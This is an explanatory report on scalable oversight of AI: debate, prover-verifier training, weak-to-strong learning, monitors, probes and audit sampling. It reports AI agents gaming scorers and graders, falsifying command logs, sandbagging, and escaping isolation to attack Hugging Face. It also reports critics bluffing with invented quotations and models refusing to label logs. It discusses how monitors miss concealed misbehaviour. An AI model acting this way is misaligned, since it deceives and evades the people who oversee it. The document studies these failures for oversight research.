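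The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials, the judge favoured longer critiques, so the critic's grew until it won almost every time. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved this but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues in which training raised accuracy but the critic misled the judge with spurious criticisms.

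A further test weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic then began to bluff, inventing quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the author had misread the problem. Letting the author reply brought accuracy almost back to the stronger judge's level. So an extra round can help when the judge is weak and the debaters are trained, though it made no difference with the stronger judge.

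### Training a model to be checkable

Another way to keep a judge from falling behind is to train it along with the model. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this with two models from the GPT-4 family, a large prover and a smaller verifier. The problems were grade-school mathematics with known answers. Each round had two stages:

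1. The verifier learned to predict which solutions were correct, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. The prover practised two roles. As a "helpful" prover, it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. As a "sneaky" prover, it earned rewards for incorrect solutions that did so.

The helpful role aims at completeness and the sneaky role tests soundness. Real models can't achieve either perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues looked for a verifier that accepted most correct solutions and was hard to fool. They tested it only against limited attacks by provers of the same kind as the helpful one, so the results are little evidence of how it would do against a much stronger attacker.

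Over the training rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover solved more problems. People who had limited time to check each solution also judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately in later rounds, although no people took part in the training.

A model trained only to get the right answer solved more problems than the model trained to be checkable, but people found its solutions hard to check. The checkable model was still more accurate than it had been before training. Kirchner and colleagues call the difference in accuracy between the two trained models a "legibility tax". A developer might accept it where undetected errors would do serious harm, but competitors who train only for correct answers would have the more accurate model.

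The same training also made the sneaky prover's errors subtler, and people became worse at spotting them. Errors that fool a small verifier seem to fool people as well, so a small model is a useful stand-in for a person here. The sneaky prover, however, must not be deployed.

### Learning from a weaker model's labels

A weak supervisor may not need to judge every answer correctly if the strong model can learn the task in spite of the supervisor's mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this idea at OpenAI. Their supervisors lacked model size. The models they used spanned a ten-million-fold range in training compute. The procedure, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes as common in later work, has three steps:

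1. Train a small model on correct answers, then have it label new examples. Its accuracy is the weak performance.
2. Train a large model on those labels, mistakes included. Its accuracy is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

(weak-to-strong performance − weak performance) ÷ (ceiling − weak performance).

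A score of 0 means the large model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it did as well as it would have if trained on correct answers.

The DeepMind debate experiment provides an example, although its judge gave rewards instead of labels. The judge could solve 66.70 per cent of the problems itself, the model trained with a critic reached 74.74 per cent, and the ceiling was 77.30 per cent. The share of the gap recovered is (74.74 − 66.70) ÷ (77.30 − 66.70) = 8.04 ÷ 10.60, or about 76 per cent. Without a critic, it is 56 per cent. Kenton and colleagues report only 45 per cent for their debate result because they measure from the 72.63 per cent that the model reached without a critic. Scores from different papers are comparable only if they are measured from the same kind of baseline.

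When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models on language tasks. They suggest that a large model already has much of the ability it needs, so the labels only have to show which task to do. For example, a model that can write complicated code probably has some ability to judge whether the code follows the user's instructions.

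A strong model may learn to imitate its supervisor's mistakes. Training the strong model to rely on its own confident predictions raised the share recovered to nearly 80 per cent on language tasks. No method worked well on every task, and results were especially poor for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to how developers use human feedback.

Later studies found further limits. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested image classifiers on degraded pictures, so the weak model had to label images unlike those it had learned from. For 11 of the 19 kinds of degradation, the strong model ended up worse than its supervisor. This is worrying for oversight because people would most need to rely on labels for unfamiliar tasks. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found larger improvements when the weak and strong models were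 closer in size.

In April 2026, AI agents beat human researchers at improving these methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. In the experiments, a model with half a billion parameters supervised a stronger model with four billion on predicting which of two chatbot answers was better.

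Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and recovered 23 per cent of the gap. The agents recovered 97 per cent within five days, for about $18,000. One of the agents' simpler methods kept only the half of the examples whose labels best fitted the patterns in the strong model's internal representations, and recovered 75 per cent.

The 97 per cent is probably too optimistic, because the agents could submit as many attempts as they liked and see the score each time. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), on new tasks, which are a better test, the best method recovered 94 per cent of the gap in mathematics and 47 per cent in coding. The second-best recovered 75 per cent in mathematics but made coding worse. One of the leading methods brought no clear improvement when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model.

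The agents also exploited the scoring system, which was in effect their verifier. Some changed a single prediction and watched whether the score went up, which revealed the correct label. In coding, the weak model was supposed to judge whether a program worked, but the agents ran the programs instead. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers tried to block them. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the cheating entries. People could catch the cheating in this case because they still understood the agents' methods.

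### Differences from overseeing advanced AI

The strong models in these experiments mostly had no aim of their own to deceive. A debater assigned the wrong answer will argue for it, but developers have usually trained the model to be honest, which may make it bad at deceiving. Kirchner's sneaky prover is closer to a real adversary because it was trained to deceive the verifier.

Kenton and colleagues instructed their model to give wrong answers. At first it did, and it sometimes revealed the instruction by writing that it was supposed to be wrong. As training continued, it solved the problems correctly instead, because correct solutions earned more reward. They call this a mild test. A model that had learned to deceive to further its own goals might hide this during training and deceive later, when it had a better opportunity.

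The researchers also needed to know the correct answers to measure success. They therefore chose tasks such as quizzes, mathematics and programming, where an answer key or a program can do the checking and a weak judge is least necessary. Telling a persuasive argument from a sound one may be much harder on a question of strategy or values. Besides measuring success with the known answers, Kirchner and colleagues used them in training, and Wen and colleagues' agents relied on a score calculated from them.

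It is also unclear how well a small model can substitute for a human judge, so results for one kind of judge may not hold for another. In 2024 tests by Khan and colleagues, people judged debates better than models did, and Carro and colleagues found that people benefited from debate more consistently than models did. Rahman and colleagues found that giving model judges the backgrounds and beliefs of human participants raised their accuracy from 69.8 to 78.5 per cent, compared with 70.1 per cent for people.

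Burns and colleagues identify two problems with using a small model in place of a person. A future model will have learned a great deal about how people think, so it may copy human mistakes more easily than today's large models copy a small model's mistakes. The training data for today's models also includes many examples of people doing these tasks well, which may make the models' abilities unusually easy to bring out. There would be no such examples for tasks beyond human ability.

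Kenton and colleagues think developers might use each generation of models to judge the next. Oversight would then be closer to their experiment, since the judge would be a somewhat weaker model with similar training.

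## How much does checking cost in practice?

If each generation of models judged the next, the verifier would be only slightly weaker than the system it checks, and perhaps not much cheaper to run. Developers already monitor AI agents this way. A monitor is a model or program that reads another system's outputs, reasoning or internal signals and flags problems. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) calls it typical for one frontier AI agent to monitor another. If a monitor about as large as the agent reads everything the agent does, it can roughly double the cost of running the agent. Using a monitor saves human time, but how much depends on how often people have to follow up on its findings.

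### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws. It intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour at its offices for a total of six days. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI systems independently of their developers, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

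For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long, and over 70,000 messages and files. If the average transcript had three million tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 90 years of full-time work to read them all. The researchers therefore delegated most of the reading to agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They spent roughly $400,000 on model use, or about $300 per transcript.

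The verifier needed far less human time than the system's output would suggest. It is unclear whether it also used less compute than the system, because OpenAI withheld details of the transcripts' length. The analysis agents read the whole set of transcripts at least twelve times, looking for a different kind of behaviour each time, and OpenAI had to raise the researchers' limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

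Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, says the analysis agents and the agents they studied were similarly capable. About 5 per cent of the agents in the incident also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of the others ran on an unreleased OpenAI model. The analysis agents still often missed key details or were overconfident. One overlooked a large amount of data when drawing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Each could read only a tiny fraction of the material at once.

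The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocent-looking description. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked another analysis agent to review the episode, it suggested that the first account might have been too harsh, partly because other agents had approved the plan. Wijk and colleagues found no specific case of an analysis agent lying, but they are not confident they would have noticed one.

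Human attention remained scarce despite all this help. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and the researchers had no time to absorb much of the output from three of their twelve searches. They also lacked transcripts, which more compute could not have supplied. OpenAI at first provided roughly 285, covering only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. The researchers discovered that some agents had falsified the record of their own commands only on the last visit, when they had a nearly complete set. At least 96 transcripts contained such falsifications, mostly obvious small tests.

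OpenAI's own investigation was much larger. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by early August the company had used 3 million hours of computing on AI chips, and its models had scanned more than 7 billion logs. Infrastructure experts valued the computing at between $4 million and $15 million, depending on the chips, with $7 million as a safe guess. At $7 million, the computing cost about a tenth of a cent per log.

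The $400,000 and the $7 million are not directly comparable, because only the $400,000 is based on the prices OpenAI charges its customers. Those prices reportedly included a 70 per cent margin in late 2025. If that still held, the outside researchers' reading cost OpenAI only about $120,000, while a customer would have paid about $23 million for the reading OpenAI did itself. Checking may also have meant that OpenAI did less research. One of its engineers said that the company was deliberately slowing research to improve security.

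Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that he was not sure why a leading developer wouldn't monitor its agents' logs constantly. Doing so might have stopped the attack early and made much of the later investigation unnecessary. But constant monitoring also produces false alarms that someone has to handle.

### What false alarms cost

Wijk and colleagues could not measure how often their analysis agents were right, because nobody had labelled the transcripts beforehand. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested AI auditors on human-labelled agent logs that METR had published in October 2025. The auditors included small models such as GPT-5 nano and much newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra.

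In one of the logs, OpenAI's o3 had to write a program for a contest problem. It found that it shared a software library with the grading program, and edited the grading function to always give itself a passing score. Every auditor caught this. Other cases were subtler, and an auditor that raises alerts more readily will catch more of them but also flag more logs that contain no cheating.

When Hall and Thompson allowed the auditors to flag 5 per cent of innocent logs, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80 per cent of the sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. The sandbagging figure is less informative about real agents, because researchers typically produced those cases by telling a model to sabotage its task and then removing the instruction from the log.

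A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent sounds low, but most agent sessions are innocent. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe attempts to evade monitoring in around 2 per cent. Severe misreporting of success was about as common. Suppose that an auditor reads 10,000 sessions, that 2 per cent contain some misbehaviour, and that the auditor performs as it did on sandbagging:

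| | Sessions | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| With misbehaviour | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| Innocent | 9,800 | 490 | 9,310 |
| Total | 10,000 | 650 | 9,350 |

Three-quarters of the alerts are false. If a person needs 15 minutes to check each alert, all 650 take about 163 hours, or four weeks of full-time work. Reviewing all 10,000 sessions at the same pace would take more than a year. The auditor therefore saves over 90 per cent of the human time, although it misses 40 bad sessions.

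False alarms are a much bigger problem when misbehaviour is rare. If one session in 10,000 is bad, a million sessions contain 100 bad ones. The same auditor catches 80 of them and raises about 50,000 false alarms, or 625 for each real case. Reviewers who see that many are likely to start dismissing alerts without looking properly. *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, an article on the news site OpenTools, gives a ratio of 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 real catches for the study itself. An auditor that catches 98 per cent of bad logs and flags 5 per cent of the rest would produce that ratio if about one log in 30 were bad.

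Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are unsuitable where catching nearly every case of misbehaviour is essential, but extremely useful for estimating how common it is. An estimate can correct for errors whose rate is known. In the example, the auditor flags 6.5 per cent of sessions. It would flag 5 per cent if every session were innocent and 80 per cent if every session were bad, so the share of bad sessions is (6.5 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5), or 2 per cent. Nobody has to review any alerts to work this out, but the two rates must be accurate. If the auditor really flags 6 per cent of innocent sessions, the same calculation gives only 0.7 per cent.

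A verifier can also fail by refusing to do the work. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 declined to label the logs, and Hall and Thompson left both models out because they wanted to keep METR's original prompt. Safeguards against hacking similarly interfered with Wijk and colleagues' analysis of a hacking incident until OpenAI gave them access to the model without those safeguards.

### Reading a model's internal signals

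A monitor needs much less compute if it can reuse computation the agent already did. As a language model processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small program trained on labelled examples to estimate from these numbers whether, say, a conversation is about building a weapon. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

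For a model with 70 billion parameters and lists of 8,192 numbers, such a probe performs about 8,000 multiplications per token, while the model performs about 70 billion. The probe therefore adds less than a millionth to the total computation. Having a second model of the same size read the same text would roughly double it.

Measured savings are smaller when the probe cannot use the computation of the system it monitors. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, built probes for the online retailer Rakuten to find personal information in text. These probes read the activations of a separate "sidecar" model, and running that model adds to the cost. In October 2025, Goodfire reported that the probes cost 10 to 500 times less than common set-ups in which a language model judges the text, with comparable accuracy.

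Goodfire also reported that probes on the sidecar model's activations scored 96 per cent, while the same model scored only 51 per cent when asked to judge the text directly. A small model can apparently contain information that its answers don't reflect. Goodfire was testing its own product, though, and finding a phone number is far easier than finding a deceptive plan.

Probes may also avoid the limit that Ball, Goldwasser and co-authors proved for filters that use less compute than the model. A user can disguise a harmful request so that the model can decode it but the filter cannot. A probe reads the activations after the model has begun decoding, so it might recognise a request that an outside filter would miss.

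However, a probe is trained to detect only what its training examples contain. Developers who trained a probe on requests for weapons could not expect it to detect agents organising an attack through a software cache. Examples of deliberate deception are also hard to obtain, since developers would have to know when a model was deceiving them. If developers rewarded a model for avoiding the probe's alerts, the model might learn to hide the signals the probe detects.

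Because a probe needs so little compute, developers can run it on every conversation and have a larger model check only the ones the probe flags. If the probe flags 5 per cent of conversations, a monitor as large as the main model adds about 5 per cent to the compute needed to run the system, instead of 100 per cent. The larger monitor can filter out many of the false alarms before any person reviews them, but it never receives the cases that the probe missed.

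### Sending doubtful cases to an expensive verifier

In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) worked out which answers a system should send from a verifier that uses few resources to one that uses more. The first verifier gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. The second, perhaps a human expert, gives a verdict that they treat as correct. They prove that if the scores are accurate probabilities, the best policy has two thresholds. The system accepts answers that score above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one, and sends the rest to the second verifier.

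The thresholds depend on what mistakes cost. Suppose asking the expert costs $10, accepting a wrong answer costs $200 and rejecting a correct one costs $50. An answer with a score of 0.98 has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, so accepting it costs $4 on average, which is less than asking the expert. Accepting is cheaper than asking whenever the score is above 0.95, and rejecting is cheaper whenever it is below 0.2. The expert should therefore see only answers that score between 0.2 and 0.95.

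For 1,000 answers, the costs might be as follows:

| Score | Answers | Decision | Mistakes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 600 | Accept | 12 wrong answers accepted | $2,400 |
| 0.6 | 250 | Ask the expert | None | $2,500 |
| 0.1 | 150 | Reject | 15 correct answers rejected | $750 |

The total is $5,650, compared with $10,000 if the expert checked everything. The expert does a quarter of the work.

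These savings require scores that are calibrated and sharp. Calibrated scores are accurate as probabilities, so 98 per cent of the answers with a score of 0.98 are correct. If only 90 per cent of them were correct, the system would accept 60 wrong answers instead of 12. The total cost would rise to $15,250, more than the cost of having the expert check everything. Scores are sharp if they are often close to 0 or 1. In the example, 75.3 per cent of the answers are correct. A verifier that gave them all a score of 0.753 would be perfectly calibrated, but the expert would have to check every answer.

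Developers may not know whether a low-resource verifier's scores are calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues designed an algorithm that does not assume they are. The user chooses the largest acceptable error rates, and the algorithm adjusts the thresholds as it learns from the expert's verdicts. It also sends the expert a small random share of the answers it would have accepted or rejected itself, because its mistakes among them would otherwise go undetected. In tests on mathematics and puzzles, the algorithm was about as reliable as having the expert check every answer, and it used far fewer resources.

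The algorithm limits the error rate over a long series of answers, whatever the answers are. This is useful for a service where each mistake does about the same harm. It protects less well against a system that is trying to get something harmful accepted. If the user allows 5 per cent of wrong answers to be accepted, a prover that submits 20 harmful answers will get about one accepted on average.

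### Checking a random sample

Random sampling lets a developer use a verifier that needs a lot of resources. For example, the developer might choose one session in every hundred for the verifier to examine thoroughly. The table shows the chance that the sample includes at least one bad session if the developer selects each session independently.

| Bad sessions | 1% checked | 10% checked | 50% checked |
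|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

As in the audit with forged receipts, a small sample will probably reveal a habit of misbehaviour but miss a single act of sabotage. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching one bad session, the developer would have to check 95 per cent of all sessions, so sampling would save almost no work. These figures hold only if the verifier recognises every bad session it examines. If it recognises 80 per cent of them, it will miss a single bad session one time in five even when it checks every session.

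Sampling works well for measuring proportions. To check whether their final set of transcripts was nearly complete, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and looked in the set for the agent that had written each one. They found 99. If the set had lacked the agents behind 5 per cent of messages, they would have found at least 99 only about 4 per cent of the time.

Rare checks might still prevent misbehaviour if the risk of being caught deters it. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) analyses this with a model from the economics of law enforcement. An agent that weighs penalties against gains will not cheat if the expected penalty is larger than the gain. If cheating earns one point and the developer checks 1 per cent of runs, a penalty of more than 100 points is enough. Fines for people cannot exceed what they own, but a developer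 can in principle set any penalty when training an AI system.

Gans and Holden identify three conditions for rare checks to deter every type of agent:

- the evidence of cheating survives attempts to hide it
- the agent cannot find out in advance whether a check will happen
- the penalty can be larger than the loss of the reward for the task

If the agent can hide the evidence from nine checks in ten, the penalty in the example has to exceed 1,000 points. If it can easily erase all the evidence, no penalty or number of checks will deter it. Large penalties also give the agent more reason to find out which runs the developer will check.

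More checking can reduce the share of cheating that a developer catches. Some agents stop cheating, but those that continue put more effort into hiding it. A fall in detected cases may therefore mean that cheating has become rarer or harder to see.

Gans and Holden blame both the penalty and the timing of the check for the Hugging Face incident. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs were impossible to break into in the intended way. An agent with an impossible task earned nothing by giving up, and the worst it expected for cheating was disqualification, which also earned nothing, so it had nothing to lose by cheating. Credit for stopping and reporting that the task was impossible would have given it an alternative.

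The agents also had reason to learn about the grader, because OpenAI had fixed it in advance. They expected it to check how they had obtained their answers, though it did not, and they attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how the grader worked. This example supports the model's prediction that the prospect of a check can lead to concealment. It is weaker evidence that large penalties would work, because a penalty in training affects an agent's later choices only if the agent learns to avoid the behaviour itself, not just the circumstances in which it was caught.

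### Spending more on the verifier

Verifiers have also become better and much cheaper. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) measured how well AI models find errors in research papers that evaluate public policies. They were interested in AI-written papers, which are too numerous for people to check by hand. In early 2025, the best models found about 30 per cent of the errors. By February 2026, they found about five in six, and in July, OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99 per cent in the study's single-error test. The lowest price for a model to find half of the errors fell about 90-fold in a year.

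Codex 5.6 Sol comes from the same model family as the analysis agents that often misread the Hugging Face transcripts. A likely reason it did better on papers is that a model can read a whole paper at once and look for known types of error. The investigators had to piece together the actions of hundreds of agents without knowing what they were looking for. A high score on the easier task of checking papers is therefore a poor guide to how much oversight a given budget will provide in an investigation like that.

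Developers can also pay to train a verifier so that each check costs less. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) at Anthropic trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to question other models and uncover hidden behaviours. They had planted these behaviours through instructions, so they knew what the auditor should find. After training, Haiku matched the larger Claude Opus 4.6 overall and scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for Opus.

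The reward was hard to design. With the first two versions, the auditor learned to make up alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. Rosu and Wang had more success when a judge compared two investigations of the same model. They also used models with nothing hidden in half of the training, because the auditor otherwise raised too many false alarms. The result supports Transluce's hope that a specialised overseer can be smaller than a general-purpose one, although planted instructions may be easier to uncover than behaviour a model has learned to conceal.

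### Dividing a budget between answers and checks

A user who wants a correct answer can spend money on more attempts or more checking. Suppose an AI system solves a problem correctly 30 per cent of the time, and a verifier accepts 90 per cent of correct answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones. Each attempt and each check costs $1. The user picks an accepted answer at random and submits it, or submits nothing if the verifier rejects them all.

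With $10, the user could buy ten attempts and no checks, but would have to pick an answer at random and be right 30 per cent of the time. Five attempts with one check each raise this to 69 per cent. Two attempts with four checks each do worse, because there is only a 51 per cent chance that at least one attempt is correct, and checking cannot raise the success rate above that.

With $30, a second check becomes worth buying. Fifteen attempts with one check each give a correct answer 79 per cent of the time. More attempts would hardly help, because about one in five accepted answers is wrong however many attempts the user buys. If the user instead buys ten attempts and submits only an answer that passes two checks, the figure rises to 92 per cent.

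That improvement depends on the two checks making independent mistakes. If the second check always repeats the first one's verdict, ten attempts give a correct answer only 78 per cent of the time, slightly less than if the user had spent the money on more attempts. A second check by a different model may therefore be more useful than another pass by the same one. This is also a reason to be cautious about having GPT-5.6 Sol investigate an incident in which other copies of GPT-5.6 Sol took part.

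## What happens to the gap as compute and other resources grow?

Any division of a budget between generating answers and checking them goes out of date as AI systems improve and computing gets cheaper. Whether oversight becomes harder depends largely on whether the verifier stays fixed while the system improves, grows in proportion to the system, or is a copy of the same model.

### Checking longer computations

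A verifier with fixed resources can check that a prover carried out a known procedure correctly, even when the computation grows enormously. The table compares three ways of checking computations of a million and a billion steps, assuming that each step consults a person or database once.

| Method | A million steps | A billion steps | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun everything | 1,000,000 steps | 1,000,000,000 steps | As much compute as the original, and access to everything it consulted |
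| Judge a debate with cross-examination | 23 bits | 33 bits | Two debaters, one of them honest and able to find any faulty step |
| Spot-check the recorded answers | About 76 answers | About 76 answers | An output that stays the same when 31 per cent of the answers are wrong, and a prover that cannot change its answers during the check |

When a computation becomes a thousand times longer, rerunning it takes a thousand times as much compute. But the judge in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' debate protocol reads just ten more bits, and the number of spot checks doesn't change.

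The spot-checking verifier must also confirm that the output follows from the recorded answers, and this work grows slowly too. In Guan and colleagues' test, the verifier's computing time rose from 0.45 milliseconds for the smallest computation to 1.9 milliseconds for the largest. For larger computations, their program's time grows with the square root of the size, so another thousandfold increase would multiply that time by about 32, although their theorem allows slower growth.

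The requirements may be harder to meet for longer computations. An honest debater may have to search a billion steps for the faulty one, even though the judge reads only 33 bits. Spot checking requires the number of tolerable errors to grow in proportion to the number of answers. If an output could tolerate only 100 wrong answers regardless of the total, the formula that gives 76 checks in the table would give about 284,000 checks for a million answers and 284 million for a billion, so the number of checks would again grow in proportion to the computation.

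### A learned verifier that stays fixed

Most verifiers used in training, such as reward models, do not check a known procedure. Training against a fixed reward model eventually leads to overoptimisation, in which the reward model's scores keep rising while the true quality of the answers falls.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using models from the GPT-3 family. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, with between three million and three billion parameters, on its preferences. They then selected answers that a small reward model scored highly, or trained a model to produce them, and treated the large reward model's scores as the answers' true quality.

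In the simplest method, best-of-*n*, a model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which says how far the chosen answers have moved from what the model would normally write. For best-of-*n* it is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, using natural logarithms. If *d* is the square root of this number, the improvement in true quality closely follows the curve

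*d*(α − β*d*).

The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how soon the reward model's errors start to lower it. Quality peaks when *d* is α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the curve is *d*(α − β log *d*), which also rises and then falls.

The table uses invented constants to show the effect of a better reward model. Both columns have α = 1, and quality is measured in standard deviations above an average answer.

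| Answers to choose from | Weaker reward model (β = 0.25) | Better reward model (β = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 150 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 1.54 |
| 60,000 | 0.66 | 1.66 |

With the weaker reward model, generating more than about 150 answers makes the chosen answer worse. With the stronger reward model, quality keeps rising until about 180,000 answers. In the experiments, α and β changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so the researchers could predict how much quality a larger reward model would allow. They also fitted the curve to data for up to 1,000 answers and used it to predict results for 60,000.

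Gao and colleagues trained two provers, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, against the same reward model, and the larger, more capable one did not exploit it any faster. True quality peaked after almost the same amount of optimisation for both, and the gap between the reward model's scores and true quality was nearly the same. This suggests that the amount of optimisation matters more than the size of the system. But the larger model was only five times the size of the smaller one, and both were far less capable than the model in Google DeepMind's 2026 debate experiment, which learned to impersonate its judge.

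Overoptimisation also occurs in some newer methods that train a model directly on people's preferences between pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning fits these methods too, with GPT-4 judging quality. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

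More human judgments help, but with sharply diminishing returns. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the achievable improvement grows roughly with the square root of either the logarithm of the number of comparisons or the KL divergence, whichever is smaller. So once the KL divergence reaches about the logarithm of the number of comparisons, further optimisation brings no benefit without more data. Doubling the improvement that 1,000 comparisons allow would require a logarithm four times as large, which means a trillion comparisons.

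The theory behind this result assumes that the quality of each possible answer is independent of the others, so learning that one answer is good gives no information about an answer that nobody has compared. Real reward models can generalise to such answers, but the formula still fitted experiments with them closely, explaining 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. In these experiments, reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from up to 300,000 comparisons supplied by a model with 70 billion parameters.

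### Choosing the best of N answers

Even a verifier whose mistakes are purely random reduces the benefit of extra compute. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) proves that when true quality and the verifier's scores both follow bell curves and have correlation *r*, choosing the highest-scoring answer gives *r* times the improvement that a perfect verifier would give.

To see why, put quality (*G*) and the verifier's score (*P*) on scales with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Quality then has a part that the score reflects and a part that it misses:

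*G* = *rP* + √(1 − *r*²) *Z*.

Here *Z* is independent of the score and averages zero. Choosing the answer with the highest score makes *P* large, but *Z* still averages zero. The expected quality of the chosen answer is therefore *r* times the expected highest score. With a perfect verifier, whose scores are the true quality, the expected quality would equal the expected highest score.

The best of 100 answers is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. A verifier whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the answers' true quality would on average pick one only 1.25 above. A perfect verifier choosing from ten answers would average 1.54 above, and the weaker verifier would need about 570 to match that. Extra compute for the prover can therefore make up for a weak verifier, but it takes a lot.

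In this model, generating more answers always helps at least a little. The fall that Gao and colleagues observed requires a different kind of error, such as a rare type of bad answer that the verifier greatly overrates. If one answer in 10,000 is like this, a set of ten will contain one about 0.1 per cent of the time, but a set of 60,000 almost certainly will. The verifier will then choose it, even though the prover was not trying to deceive anyone.

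Reddy and Karmakar found this pattern when a simple learned verifier chose between short computer programs. They compared it with a perfect check, which ran the programs. With 2,048 programs to choose from, the perfect check's choices were right on 83 per cent of test cases on average. The learned verifier did best with about 512 programs. With 2,048, its choices were right on only 10 per cent of test cases, barely better than picking at random.

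Their tests also show that the correlation is a poor guide outside the bell-curve model. In a larger set of programs, a verifier with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved 32 per cent of the quality that a perfect verifier would, well below the 50 per cent one might expect from the rule. Language models that judged real code had a correlation of only 0.12 but achieved 74 per cent. A randomly chosen answer would probably have achieved part of that 74 per cent. The judges may also have ranked the best answers accurately despite misjudging the rest.

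A verifier doesn't need much new information to remain useful. When Reddy and Karmakar trained a model against a frozen reward model, its scores rose while the true success of its programs fell by 90 per cent. When they repeated the training but regularly updated the reward model with test results for 10 per cent of the programs, the trained model's true success was six times as high as with the frozen one. Such updates are easy for programs, because running them shows immediately whether they work, but new evidence about a business plan or a claim about long-term safety may arrive too late.

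### A verifier that grows with the system

Developers can also replace the verifier with a more capable one each time the system improves. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies when a less capable overseer can keep up. It uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. A player rated 400 points above an opponent has ten-to-one odds of winning, or about a 91 per cent chance.

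Each language model had a rating for general capability, based on how often people preferred its answers to those of other chatbots. Engels and colleagues had the models play four games and rated each model separately as an overseer and as an adversary. The last column of the table gives their estimate of how often oversight succeeds when the adversary's general capability rating is 400 points higher than the overseer's.

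| Game | Adversary | Overseer | As general capability rises | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | A player who secretly eliminates others | The other players, who vote on whom to remove | Both improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Debaters with opposing answers | The judge | Judges improve, debaters hardly change | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A programmer who hides a flaw | An inspector of the code | Both improve, adversaries faster | 10.0% |
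| Wargames | An AI that tries to escape in a simulated story | A monitor that tries to stop it | Overseers improve, adversaries hardly change | 9.4% |

The debate result is the least impressive, although it looks the best, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. In the other games, guessing almost never succeeds.

In the code game, stronger adversaries won more often mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Working backdoors written by more capable models were no harder to detect. The low success rate therefore partly measures programming skill.

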